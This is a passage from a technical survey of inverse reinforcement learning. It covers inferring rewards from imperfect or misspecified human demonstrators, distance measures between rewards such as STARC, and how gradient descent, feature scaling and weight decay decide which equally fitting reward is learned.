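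The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the bounds, because only the feasible-set method had the baseline policy to compare with. The scores alone also don't show how well the inferred reward separates good policies from bad ones. A constant reward would score a perfect zero, although the selection rule avoids constant rewards.

Kim and colleagues addressed this more directly by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators could name only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The baseline wrote "unknown" every time. The trained model then had to score a fully correct solution higher than one with a single wrong tool name.

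It did so in 63.7 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent that Kim and colleagues assign to a constant reward. Most of its training examples had "unknown" in place of a tool name, so a method that rewards common behaviour could easily learn to reward that placeholder. The baseline, however, clearly linked the placeholder to bad solutions.

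### If nobody knows the bound

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may not be available in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them gradually, while checking the learned reward's performance on separate data and how far it violates the constraints. Checking whether the feasible set is empty can't reveal that a bound is too tight, because constant rewards satisfy any bound and remain in the set even when the bound excludes the true reward.

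An earlier way to learn from imperfect people requires only that their demonstrations be ranked. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, an algorithm that looks for a reward that explains the ranking rather than one that justifies the demonstrations themselves. It adds up the inferred rewards along each demonstration and models the probability that one ranks above another as a softmax of the two totals. A single strict comparison rules out both constant rewards and the negative of the true reward.

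Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, produce the ranking without human judges. Their algorithm, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrator and then adds increasing amounts of random noise to it. It ranks the noisier runs lower, assuming that the demonstrator is better than chance and that noise makes the policy perform worse.

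They also prove that an agent trained on an inferred reward will outperform the demonstrator if the demonstrator's suboptimality exceeds the combined effect of errors in the reward and in the agent's training. With a discount factor of 0.95, an error of up to 0.01 in each state's reward contributes 0.4 to that combined effect. The guarantee is easier to obtain with a poor demonstrator because there is more room for improvement.

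The ranking can make a large difference. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) compares two Bayesian methods on 100 small grid worlds with imperfect demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, the average loss of the resulting policy was 0.006 for the method that used the ranking and 3.078 for standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Adding 10 more demonstrations didn't help the standard method. A variant given labels for good and bad demonstrations had a lower loss, but it was still at least 0.843.

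People with different specialities can be hard to rank, and Kim and colleagues' equally limited demonstrators have no strict order. Kim and colleagues also construct a case where a ranking method fails even though one demonstrator is optimal. That demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two others nearly always take the second-best, and a fourth always takes the worst. The method compares the worst demonstrator with each of the other three, and gives all the reward to the second-best action. However, the case omits the comparisons between the best demonstrator and each of the two second-best ones, which the same ranking would supply. With those comparisons included, the method would give all the reward to the best action.

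Without bounds or rankings, the data may again fail to determine the sign. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each demonstrator's data are a mixture of the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour, in unknown proportions. Its algorithm learns to score actions by estimating which demonstrator each one came from. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" and changing each demonstrator's share of good behaviour from α to 1 − α leaves the mixtures unchanged, so the algorithm can score bad actions above good ones.

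Pan and colleagues correct this by asking an expert to check the labels of five state-action pairs and reversing all the scores if most of the labels are wrong. Checking only one pair worked about as well. In their harder test, only 5 to 15 per cent of each demonstrator's data came from the good policy, so assuming that most of the recorded behaviour was good would have led to the wrong sign.

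## What happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Every identification result so far assumes a rule that turns the demonstrator's reward into behaviour. People don't follow any of these rules exactly, so it matters whether a slightly wrong rule leads to a slightly wrong reward or a completely wrong one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out a framework for this question, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extended it.

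### When a wrong rule still gives the right answer

Let f be the rule that the observer assumes the demonstrator uses to turn a reward into a policy, and let g be the rule the demonstrator follows. If the true reward is r*, the observer sees the policy g(r*) and looks for a reward r with f(r) = g(r*). The inference succeeds if r and r* belong to the same class. Skalse and Abate consider two kinds of class: rewards that rank all policies in the same order, and rewards that have the same optimal policies. The first is stricter, and two rewards meet it exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

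The rule f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(r₁) = g(r₂), then r₁ and r₂ are in the same class.
2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
3. If f(r₁) = f(r₂), then r₁ and r₂ are in the same class.
4. f and g are different.

The third condition means that f would give the right answer if it were the true rule. It excludes cases in which f cannot identify the reward's class from some behavior, but the demonstrator happens never to behave that way. Given this condition, f is robust to g exactly when g(r) = f(t(r)) for every reward r, where t changes rewards only within their classes. The real demonstrator must therefore behave just as the assumed one would with an equivalent reward. For example, f is robust to a wrong temperature, because the error only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number.

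The table lists the errors each standard rule tolerates. The entropy rule, also known as maximum causal entropy, is called noisily optimal in earlier sections.

| Assumed rule | To rank all policies correctly | To find the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Fails even without an error, except in trivial environments | No error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any wrong positive temperature, but nothing else | Any rule that gives every action some probability and makes the optimal actions the most likely |
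| Entropy | Any wrong positive temperature, but nothing else | Any rule that matches the entropy policy of some reward with the same optimal policies |

The temperature may depend on the reward, but it can't vary from state to state if the observer needs the full ranking of policies. The optimal rule allows no error because an optimal policy contains only enough information to identify the optimal policies. From a noisy policy, the observer can also infer the size of the reward relative to the temperature, and an error that affects only this size does no harm.

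An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can infer the wrong reward from an entropy-maximising demonstrator, because the bonus for randomness can make a worse action more likely. Suppose the demonstrator can take a reward of 1 and finish, or take nothing and go on to a final choice between ten options that also earn nothing. With λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the bonus makes the final choice worth 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15, so the demonstrator goes on 54 per cent of the time. The observer would conclude that going on earns more.

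### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

The standard rules all fail if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong. Skalse and Abate prove this for a much wider range of rules. A rule fails under any wrong discount factor if potential shaping doesn't affect the policy that the rule produces and actions make some difference to what happens next. A rule fails under any wrong transition probabilities if S′-redistribution doesn't affect the policy.

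Suppose that the demonstrator in the two-state example has a discount factor of 0.9 and receives a reward of −1.8 for moving from L to R, 1.2 for each step it stays in R, and 2 for leaving R. This reward function is the original one plus potential shaping, so with λ = 1 the demonstrator behaves as it would under the original reward, leaving L 66.5 per cent of the time and staying in R 84.4 per cent of the time. The observer wrongly believes that the discount factor is 0.5, and with that value both inferred rewards in the table reproduce the observed policy exactly.

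| Reward | Stay in L | Move from L | Stay in R | Move from R | Best policy at 0.5 | Best policy at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | −1.8 | 1.2 | 2 | Stay in either state | Go to R and stay |
| Inferred, v(R) = 0 | −1.09 | −0.41 | −0.17 | −1.86 | Go to R and stay | Go to R and stay |
| Inferred, v(R) = −3 | −1.09 | 1.09 | −1.67 | −4.86 | Go to R and stay | Go to L and stay |

The patient demonstrator accepts a penalty of 1.8 to move to R because it keeps receiving reward there. An observer who thinks the demonstrator is impatient underestimates this penalty and concludes that even an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 should go to R. Under the true reward, such an agent should stay in L. Correcting the discount factor afterwards doesn't fix the error, because an agent optimizing the second inferred reward then goes to L, the opposite of what the demonstrator wants.

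Skalse and Abate illustrate wrong transition probabilities with a slippery grid. An agent that steps right lands directly to the right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right, each with probability one third. Suppose it gets −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. Stepping right earns 1 on average, so the agent does it often. An observer who believes steps never slip would conclude that the agent likes landing directly to the right.

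This failure can't occur if the reward depends only on the state and action. Even then, a Boltzmann-rational model with the wrong transition probabilities ranks policies correctly only if the error changes every policy exactly as a different temperature would.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An inferred reward can be in the wrong class but still be nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore asked how large the error can be. Comparing two rewards number by number would be misleading. Doubling a reward changes its numbers but not its ranking of policies, whereas a tiny reward and its negative have similar numbers and opposite rankings. Their measure, called STARC (standardised reward comparison), has three steps:

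1. Replace each reward with the one that has the smallest sum of squares among those that differ from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide each result by its length, the square root of its sum of squares.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In the two-state example, the first step turns the true reward of 1 for staying in R into −0.2 for staying in L, −0.1 for moving out of L, 0.7 for staying in R and −0.4 for leaving R. The distance from the true reward to the penalties-only reward is 0.31.

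A small STARC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst returns. If the distance is large, some policy change that looks like an improvement under the wrong reward greatly lowers the true return. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. According to Skalse and Abate, an earlier measure, EPIC, also limits the loss but ignores the transition probabilities, while another, DARD, uses some information about them but has no proven limit on the loss.

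By this measure, some errors that violate the exact conditions are small. In the two-state example, if a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has the original reward and the observer assumes the entropy rule, the distance between the true and inferred rewards is 0.04.

Skalse and Abate prove that it is impossible to guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 for all rewards, however small the error in either the discount factor or the transition probabilities. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. The distance depends on which true reward produced the behaviour. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the distance is calculated with the assumed value. The same behaviour then gives a distance of 0.08 if the demonstrator has the original reward and 0.55 if it has the true reward in the table above.

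A small error in the policy can also reverse the inferred reward. In the two-option example with λ = 1, a demonstrator who values the first option 0.02 more than the second chooses the first 50.5 per cent of the time. If the demonstrator values the second 0.02 more, that share falls to 49.5 per cent. The policies differ by one percentage point, but the distance between the rewards is 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove that every rule under which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this problem.

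Fixing the overall size of the reward doesn't help either. Rewards of 10.01 and 9.99 have the same sum of squares as rewards of 9.99 and 10.01, and both pairs lead to nearly even choices.

### Is an approximate model good enough?

Practical uses rarely need an exact reward, so these worst cases arguably matter little. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, accept that small, carefully chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors. But they give assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, and they tested their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. The two-option example illustrates this proportional relationship. If the observer records 81 per cent instead of 80, the inferred difference between the options changes by about 0.06. Near certainty the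 relationship is much steeper, and recording 98 per cent instead of 99 changes the difference by 0.7.

Skalse and Abate object that this work compares rewards number by number, assumes that a single reward fits the data best, and relies on strong log-concavity without showing when it holds. Strong log-concavity means the fit gets worse at a minimum rate in every direction away from the best reward. Potential shaping leaves the fit unchanged, so the condition can hold only if other assumptions already rule out potential shaping.

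The two results are compatible because they use different measures of error. Changing the difference in reward between two options from 0.02 to −0.02 is a small numerical error, but it reverses their ranking. An agent that acts on the reversed reward loses only 0.02 per choice, but the error is the maximum under STARC, which ignores the scale of rewards. This case therefore matters little to an observer who cares about absolute losses. An observer who knows that the rewards differ by at least 1 can rule it out, since the demonstrator would then choose the first option at least 73 per cent or at most 27 per cent of the time.

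Errors in the discount factor are harder to dismiss, but their effect depends on how large the rewards can be. Suppose the true reward is the original one plus shaping with potential v(R) at R and zero at L. When the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.5, the true advantage of moving out of L at that factor is

0.5 − (error in the discount factor) × v(R)

The inferred reward always favours moving. If the real discount factor is 0.9, this is wrong when v(R) exceeds 1.25. If it is 0.51, this is wrong only when v(R) exceeds 50, which means that the demonstrator gets a reward below −25 for entering R and then more than 25 per step. The theorem applies equally to both cases because it allows rewards of any size. An observer who can rule out such large, offsetting rewards can tolerate an error of 0.01 in the discount factor in this example, but not 0.4.

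Skalse and Abate consider restrictions of this kind. For example, if only one transition can carry a reward, potential shaping can't turn one permitted reward into another. In the two-state example, an observer might assume that only staying in R is rewarded and that the discount factor is 0.5. That reward would then have to be 1.69 to explain how often the demonstrator leaves L, but 1.23 to explain how often it stays in R, so the observer could tell that some assumption is wrong. But such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

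### Demonstrators who change their minds

Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps ahead a weight of 1/(1 + ct) for some positive number c. Exponential discounting is the only kind under which preferences between future rewards never change merely because time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what an observer can infer about people who discount hyperbolically.

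In their example, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits of exercise are worth 30 one step later. Going home earns nothing. With c = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to deal with this conflict:

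- A resolute person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive person doesn't foresee the change of mind, buys the membership and goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees it and never buys the membership.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting and perfect optimality would conclude that the naive person enjoys buying memberships.

Knowing the correct model doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that, in environments where every run ends after a limited number of steps, noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated models determine the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. This modified shaping has no simple formula, but it can be calculated backwards from the final step. For the naive person, it allows a reward of 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for everything else. This reward gives the same action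 values as the original in both decisions, so the behaviour is the same at every temperature. But with an exponential discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to exercise under the original reward and to buy the membership and go home under the new one. An observer therefore can't tell from this behaviour whether the person would benefit from help sticking to the plan.

In almost every environment of this kind, every reward has an alternative that demonstrations cannot distinguish from it but that has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight that the person gives to a reward one step ahead. Skalse and Abate leave open how wrong the inferred reward can be if the observer assumes the wrong discount function.

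### Better models of people

More realistic models should reduce these errors. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. Nobody knows the true reward of a real person, so researchers usually have to judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model people who look only a limited number of steps ahead, and further in some situations than in others. Their algorithm first learns one reward and several policies that plan to different depths, then learns how to mix these policies in each state. They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. On episodes not used for training, it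 predicted 64.7 per cent of actions in the crossing task and 71.8 per cent in the driving task, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard adversarial method.

The learned reward was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the better predictions are not evidence of a more accurate reward. The final stage couldn't have changed the reward, because the algorithm had already fixed it. The inferred planning depths did correlate with participants' reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that the depths capture something real about how people plan.

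A model can also be wrong about what the demonstrator knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that records of decisions may omit information that the decision-maker had. For example, a doctor may change a treatment because the patient looks worse, and an observer who has only the chart may attribute the change to the doctor's preferences. The researchers developed an algorithm to estimate how much information could be missing, and tested it on navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records.

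Many models also assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout the recording. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead infers the reward of someone who is still learning, without assuming they are noisily optimal.

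## Which reward gradient descent reaches

When many rewards fit the demonstrations equally well and an algorithm has no stated rule for choosing among them, the reward it returns depends on the starting values, the scale of the features and the kind of step the optimiser takes. The simplest case to analyse is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with one free reward for each state-action pair, where one can calculate the final reward in advance. This method assumes that the demonstrator is noisily optimal.

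### The loss and its gradient

For a candidate reward r, let π_r be the noisily optimal policy, V_r its value with the bonuses for randomness included, and d_r its occupancy measure. If d_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and μ gives the starting probabilities, the training loss is

L(r) = Σ μ(s) V_r(s) − Σ d_E(s,a) r(s,a)

The loss simplifies to −λ Σ d_E(s,a) log π_r(a|s) by the softmax formula and the balance of visits. Minimising it therefore makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible under π_r.

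The name "maximum entropy" comes from another way of posing the same problem: find the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's average features. Each matching requirement has a multiplier, a number that measures how strongly that requirement constrains the policy, and these multipliers are the weights of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023) derives the loss this way for agents whose objective is long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum.

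The loss is convex, so every minimum is global. For any fixed policy, the return is linear in r and the bonus for randomness does not depend on r. V_r is convex because it is the maximum of these linear functions, and subtracting the demonstrator's return, which is linear, keeps the loss convex. This result depends on the reward being linear in its parameters. For more general reward models, such as neural networks, Wu and colleagues guarantee only that their algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero.

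The slope of a maximum equals the slope of whichever function attains it, so the gradient is the model's occupancy minus the demonstrator's:

∂L/∂r(s,a) = d_r(s,a) − d_E(s,a)

Gradient descent raises the reward of state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits more often than the model does, and lowers the reward of those the demonstrator visits less often.

In the two-state example, take the demonstrator who moves out of L 80 per cent of the time and stays in R 80 per cent of the time, with λ = 1 and runs that start in L. If every reward starts at zero, the model initially chooses at random, and the first gradient is as follows.

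| | Stay in L | Move from L | Stay in R | Move from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's visits | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Demonstrator's visits | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 0.51 | −0.21 | −0.39 | 0.09 |

### The nearest reward that fits

Potential shaping changes the reward without changing the policy, so every shaping term is a flat direction of the loss. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes the fitting rewards as an affine subspace, which is a flat surface such as a line or a plane that need not pass through zero. A gradient has no component along a flat direction. The balance of visits gives the same result directly, because for any policy with starting probabilities μ and any function w of the state,

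Σ d(s,a) [w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′)] = Σ μ(s) w(s)

The right-hand side does not depend on the policy, so subtracting the demonstrator's equation from the model's gives zero. The gradient is therefore orthogonal to every shaping term. In the example, shaping with w(L) = 1 and w(R) = 0 changes the four rewards by 0.5, 1, 0 and −0.5. The dot product of these changes with the gradient in the table is 0.255 − 0.21 + 0 − 0.045 = 0.

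Gradient descent thus never changes the shaping component of its starting reward. It moves at right angles to the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations until it reaches that set, so it ends at the reward in the set nearest to its starting point. If it starts from zero, it ends at the one with the smallest norm.

In the two-option example, the starting point determines which reward gradient descent reaches. The gradient for the first option is the model's probability of choosing it minus 0.8, and the gradient for the second is the same number with the opposite sign. The sum of the two rewards therefore never changes, while their difference moves towards log 4 = 1.386. Gradient descent converges to (0.693, −0.693) from (0, 0) and to (2.193, 0.807) from (3, 0). With either result, the model chooses the first option 80 per cent of the time.

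In the two-state example, the limit from zero is

| | Stay in L | Move from L | Stay in R | Move from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm reward | −0.832 | 0.277 | 0.832 | −0.277 |

We find this reward by starting with the logarithms of the action probabilities, which always fit, and adding the shaping that makes the result perpendicular to both shaping directions. Here that shaping has v(L) = 1.555 and v(R) = 2.110, and it reduces the sum of squares from 5.28 to 1.54.

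A minimum-norm reward is perpendicular to all shaping, including the addition of a constant, so its values add up to zero. In each state, the rewards for the available actions add up to γ times the total reward for the actions that lead there. In R, for instance, they add up to 0.555, half of the 1.109 total for moving to R from L and staying in R. A minimum-norm reward therefore tends to be high both for entering a valuable state and for acting in it, whether or not the demonstrator's own reward has this pattern.

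The principle is well known for least squares, which adjusts x to bring Ax close to b. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that if many values of x fit exactly, gradient descent with very small steps from zero selects the one with the smallest norm, provided that it converges to a fit. Josz (2026), in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, states more generally that the limit is the minimum-norm solution plus the part of the starting point that lies in the flat directions. The argument also applies to the inverse problem because it relies only on the directions of the gradients. Convexity ensures that training with small enough steps converges when a fitting reward exists.

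Skalse and Abate arrive at the same reward without considering training. To compute their STARC distance, they first replace each reward with its smallest equivalent, which they show can be found by projecting the reward onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ. If the demonstrator's true reward is 1 for staying in R, gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the standardised reward −0.2, −0.1, 0.7 and −0.4. With the bonuses for randomness included, starting in R is worth 0.50 more than starting in L under this reward, compared with 0.70 more under the true reward. Training longer or collecting more demonstrations would not reduce this error.

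Two practical details can disturb this result. If chance affects transitions or starting states and the program estimates the gradient from sampled runs, the sampled visits satisfy the balance only on average, so the shaping component wanders randomly. If the model's runs start from a different mix of states than the demonstrator's, the two sides of the balance no longer cancel, and the shaping component drifts steadily for as long as training continues. Neither problem arises if the program calculates the gradient of log π_r exactly for the recorded actions, because shaping does not affect π_r. However, the loss in that form may no longer be convex if the recording is short.

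### Feature scaling, adaptive steps and weight decay

Which reward is nearest depends on how distance is measured, and that depends on how the program parameterizes the rewards. Suppose the program stores one reward as three times a parameter. Changing the parameter then changes the reward three times as much, and the loss is also three times as sensitive to the parameter, so each step moves that reward nine times as far as it otherwise would. If the first option's reward in the two-option example is stored this way, training from zero ends at (1.248, −0.139) instead of (0.693, −0.693).

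The table shows the effects of different choices in the two-state example. All five rewards reproduce the 80/20 policy exactly. The last column gives the prediction for a new environment in which both actions in L lead back to L.

| Training from zero or very close to it | Stay in L | Move from L | Stay in R | Move from R | Chooses "move" in new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.832 | 0.277 | 0.832 | −0.277 | 75% |
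| Features for staying three times larger | −0.913 | 0.034 | 0.913 | −0.034 | 72% |
| Features for moving three times larger | −0.462 | 1.386 | 0.462 | −1.386 | 86% |
| Equal steps for every reward | −0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 80% |
| Each reward stored as a square | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 80% |

The demonstrator appears to care almost entirely about where it stays if the features for staying are larger, and mostly about making the right move if the features for moving are larger. The recorded behaviour supports both descriptions equally, and the difference between them comes only from how the program scales the features.

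The row for equal steps represents optimisers that use only the sign of each partial derivative. Zhao describes Lion, an optimiser of this kind, and explains that the widely used Adam also changes the geometry of training by rescaling each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. In this example, if runs start in L, equal steps lead to the fitting reward with the smallest maximum absolute value. If runs start in R, the same optimiser reaches a different reward, although the limit of the plain gradient is the same for both starting states.

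Storing each reward as the square of a parameter keeps every reward non-negative. A reward near zero then changes very slowly, because its parameter has little effect on it. Zhao shows for least squares that this favours sparse solutions. If training starts from very small positive values, it approaches the non-negative solution with the smallest sum. In the two-state example, that solution assigns a reward of 1.386 to moving from L and to staying in R, and zero to the other two state-action pairs. This resembles the solution favoured by Ng and Russell's penalty on absolute values, although the loss contains no such penalty.

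Feature scaling also affects how quickly training finds a good policy. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) point out that the guarantee for Abbeel and Ng's earlier method, which matches the demonstrator's average features, holds only if the features are scaled correctly. Neu and Szepesvári instead adjusted the reward so that the resulting policy resembled the demonstrator's. They compared plain gradients with natural gradients, which measure step size by how much the policy changes, and with RPROP, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

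Their main test used a 10 × 10 grid, a reward built from five features, and ten runs of 100 steps by an optimal demonstrator. When they mixed the features with a random matrix, so that the features could still express the true reward, the plain gradient's error after 100 iterations rose from 0.0011 to 0.0256. The natural gradient's error fell from 0.0051 to zero, and RPROP's changed little, from 0.013 to 0.011. When they instead added random noise to the features, the errors were 0.138 for plain gradients, 0.016 for natural gradients and 0.020 for RPROP.

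These errors measure the difference between policies, not how close the rewards were. Natural gradients make the sequence of policies independent of the features' scale, but the scale still affects which of the equally good rewards is chosen. Neu and Szepesvári calculate natural gradients with a generalised inverse, which, like a plain gradient, does not move the parameters along flat directions. In the two-option example with the tripled parameter, a natural gradient would also end at (1.248, −0.139).

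Weight decay removes the dependence on the starting point. It adds a penalty of (c/2) Σ r(s,a)² to the loss, so only one reward minimises the total. In the flat directions, only the penalty changes the reward, and it shrinks the shaping component in proportion to e^(−ct), where t is the training time (the step size multiplied by the number of steps, for small steps). In the two-option example, a reward that starts at (3, 0) has a sum of 3. With c = 0.1, that sum falls to 1.10 by time 10 and approaches zero as training continues.

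Weight decay makes the fit slightly worse. With c = 0.1, the final difference between the options is 1.08 instead of 1.386, so the model predicts the first option 75 per cent of the time. As c approaches zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm reward, which Zhao proves for least squares. Weak weight decay therefore leads to the same reward as starting at zero, if training runs long enough for the decay to take effect.

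*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that an observer can also convert the resulting reward to match a chosen anchor without solving the inverse problem again. The choice of reward then rests on a stated assumption instead of being accidental.

### When the demonstrator never makes the other choice

If the demonstrator always picks the first option, no finite reward fits exactly. A larger difference Δ between the options always brings the model's probability closer to 1 and lowers the loss a little further. Starting from zero, with λ = 1 and very small steps, the difference at training time t satisfies

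e^Δ + Δ = 1 + 2t

| Training time | Inferred difference | Predicted share of second option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 5.28 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 7.60 | 0.05% |

Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the number that the observer reports, so the number depends on when training stopped. The observer can infer from the data only that the demonstrator's preference for the first option is strong compared with the noise, so the number does not measure how strong that preference is.

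This can happen even if the demonstrator is not perfectly consistent. Someone who picks the first option 80 per cent of the time has a 33 per cent chance of picking it in all five recorded choices. In a large environment, an observer may see many states only once, and a single visit always looks consistent. Near-certain choices cause a milder form of the problem. If the demonstrator picks the first option 99 per cent of the time, the correct difference is 4.60, but the learned difference is still below 2.90 at time 10.

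Weight decay keeps the learned reward finite, but the decay strength c sets the reward's scale. For a demonstrator who always picks the first option, the final difference in reward between the options is 2.13 with c = 0.1 and 3.91 with c = 0.01.

The proportions between rewards can converge even as the rewards keep growing. Zhao describes a result for classifiers that can separate their training examples perfectly. Under losses of this type, the weights grow roughly in proportion to log t, and their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin for its norm. The two-state example has the same kind of limit when the demonstrator always moves from L and always stays in R, because once the gaps between action values are large, the loss depends on them almost exactly as a classifier's loss depends on its margins. The four rewards approach the proportions −3 : 1 : 3 : −1,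 which make the smaller of the two gaps as large as possible for a given sum of squared rewards.

Training in effect applies a margin rule, as Ng and Russell did deliberately. Their rule added up the gaps and penalised absolute values, while training maximises the smallest gap and limits the sum of squares. The minimum-norm reward for the 80/20 demonstrator has the same proportions, because its two gaps are also equal.

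### Learning rationality and reward together

An observer who doesn't know the demonstrator's rationality β might fit it along with the reward r. The data determine only the product βr, but training will still return values for both β and r.

Write the loss as a function of u = βr, and let G be its gradient with respect to u. By the chain rule, gradient descent with very small steps, known as gradient flow, changes the parameters at the rates

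dr/dt = −βG

dβ/dt = −G · r

where G · r is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The rate of change of β² is 2β dβ/dt = −2β G · r. The rate of change of ‖r‖², the sum of squared rewards, is 2r · dr/dt = −2β G · r. The two rates are equal, so β² − ‖r‖² keeps its initial value throughout training. Josz describes the same conservation law for the simpler loss (xy − 1)², under which x² − y² never changes.

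If the observer in the two-option example fixes the second option's reward at zero, the only reward left to learn is the difference Δ. Every fit must satisfy βΔ = 1.386, and the starting values determine which fit training reaches.

| Starting β | Starting Δ | Final β | Final Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.405 | 0.987 |
| −1 | 0 | −1.405 | −0.987 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.180 | 1.175 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.001 | 0.139 |
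| 0.5 | −1 | −1.030 | −1.346 |

Starting gradient descent at β = 1 and at β = −1 leads to mirror-image results. The loss is identical at every stage of the two runs, so no one could tell from the training record that one of them had the wrong sign.

If the rewards start at zero, β² never falls below its initial value, so β can't pass through zero and keeps its initial sign. A program that initially models the demonstrator as fairly rational will therefore infer that the demonstrator is pursuing reward. This initialization has the same effect as the normative assumption that β is positive, although the loss contains no such assumption.

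The last row of the table shows that starting with a positive β does not always lead to the correct sign for the reward. There the starting reward has the wrong sign and is larger in size than β, so the reward keeps its sign and β changes to fit it. An observer who relies on the starting point to determine the sign should therefore start with small rewards.

The scale is just as arbitrary. When β starts at 10, gradient descent mostly changes the reward and barely moves β. When β starts near zero, β and the reward difference end up almost equal. The anchor also affects the result. If the rewards of both options are free and start at zero, starting β at 1 leads to β = 1.265 and a reward difference of 1.096, because gradient descent now adjusts two rewards instead of one.

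Finite steps slightly weaken the conservation law. With one reward and a step size of α, each step multiplies β² − Δ² by 1 − α²G², which is very close to 1 for small steps and gets closer as the fit improves. Josz studies normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length, so its steps don't shrink with the gradient. For the loss (xy − 1)², he proves that it almost always converges to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) if the step size shrinks slowly enough. These are the flattest minima, where the loss rises least steeply around the fit. The same calculation for β and Δ gives 1.177 for both or −1.177 for both. Normalised steps can therefore make the scale independent of the starting point, but the sign still depends on it.

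### Starting a learned planner near optimality

Human errors are more varied than a single β can express, so one might let a program learn the demonstrator's whole planning method. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that allows only random errors can't distinguish these two explanations.

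They represented the planner as a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy through steps like those of a standard planning algorithm. Since the network is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the planner, the reward or both. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on many maps, but this assumption still leaves the sign of the reward undetermined.

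One of their algorithms resolved this with data. It received 7,000 policies together with the true rewards, trained the planner on them, and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 other policies. The other algorithm received 8,000 policies and no rewards, and relied on its starting point:

1. Simulate an optimal agent on 7,000 random maps and train the planner to copy it.
2. Keep this planner fixed and infer a reward for each of the demonstrator's policies.
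3. Starting from these values, train the planner and the rewards together.

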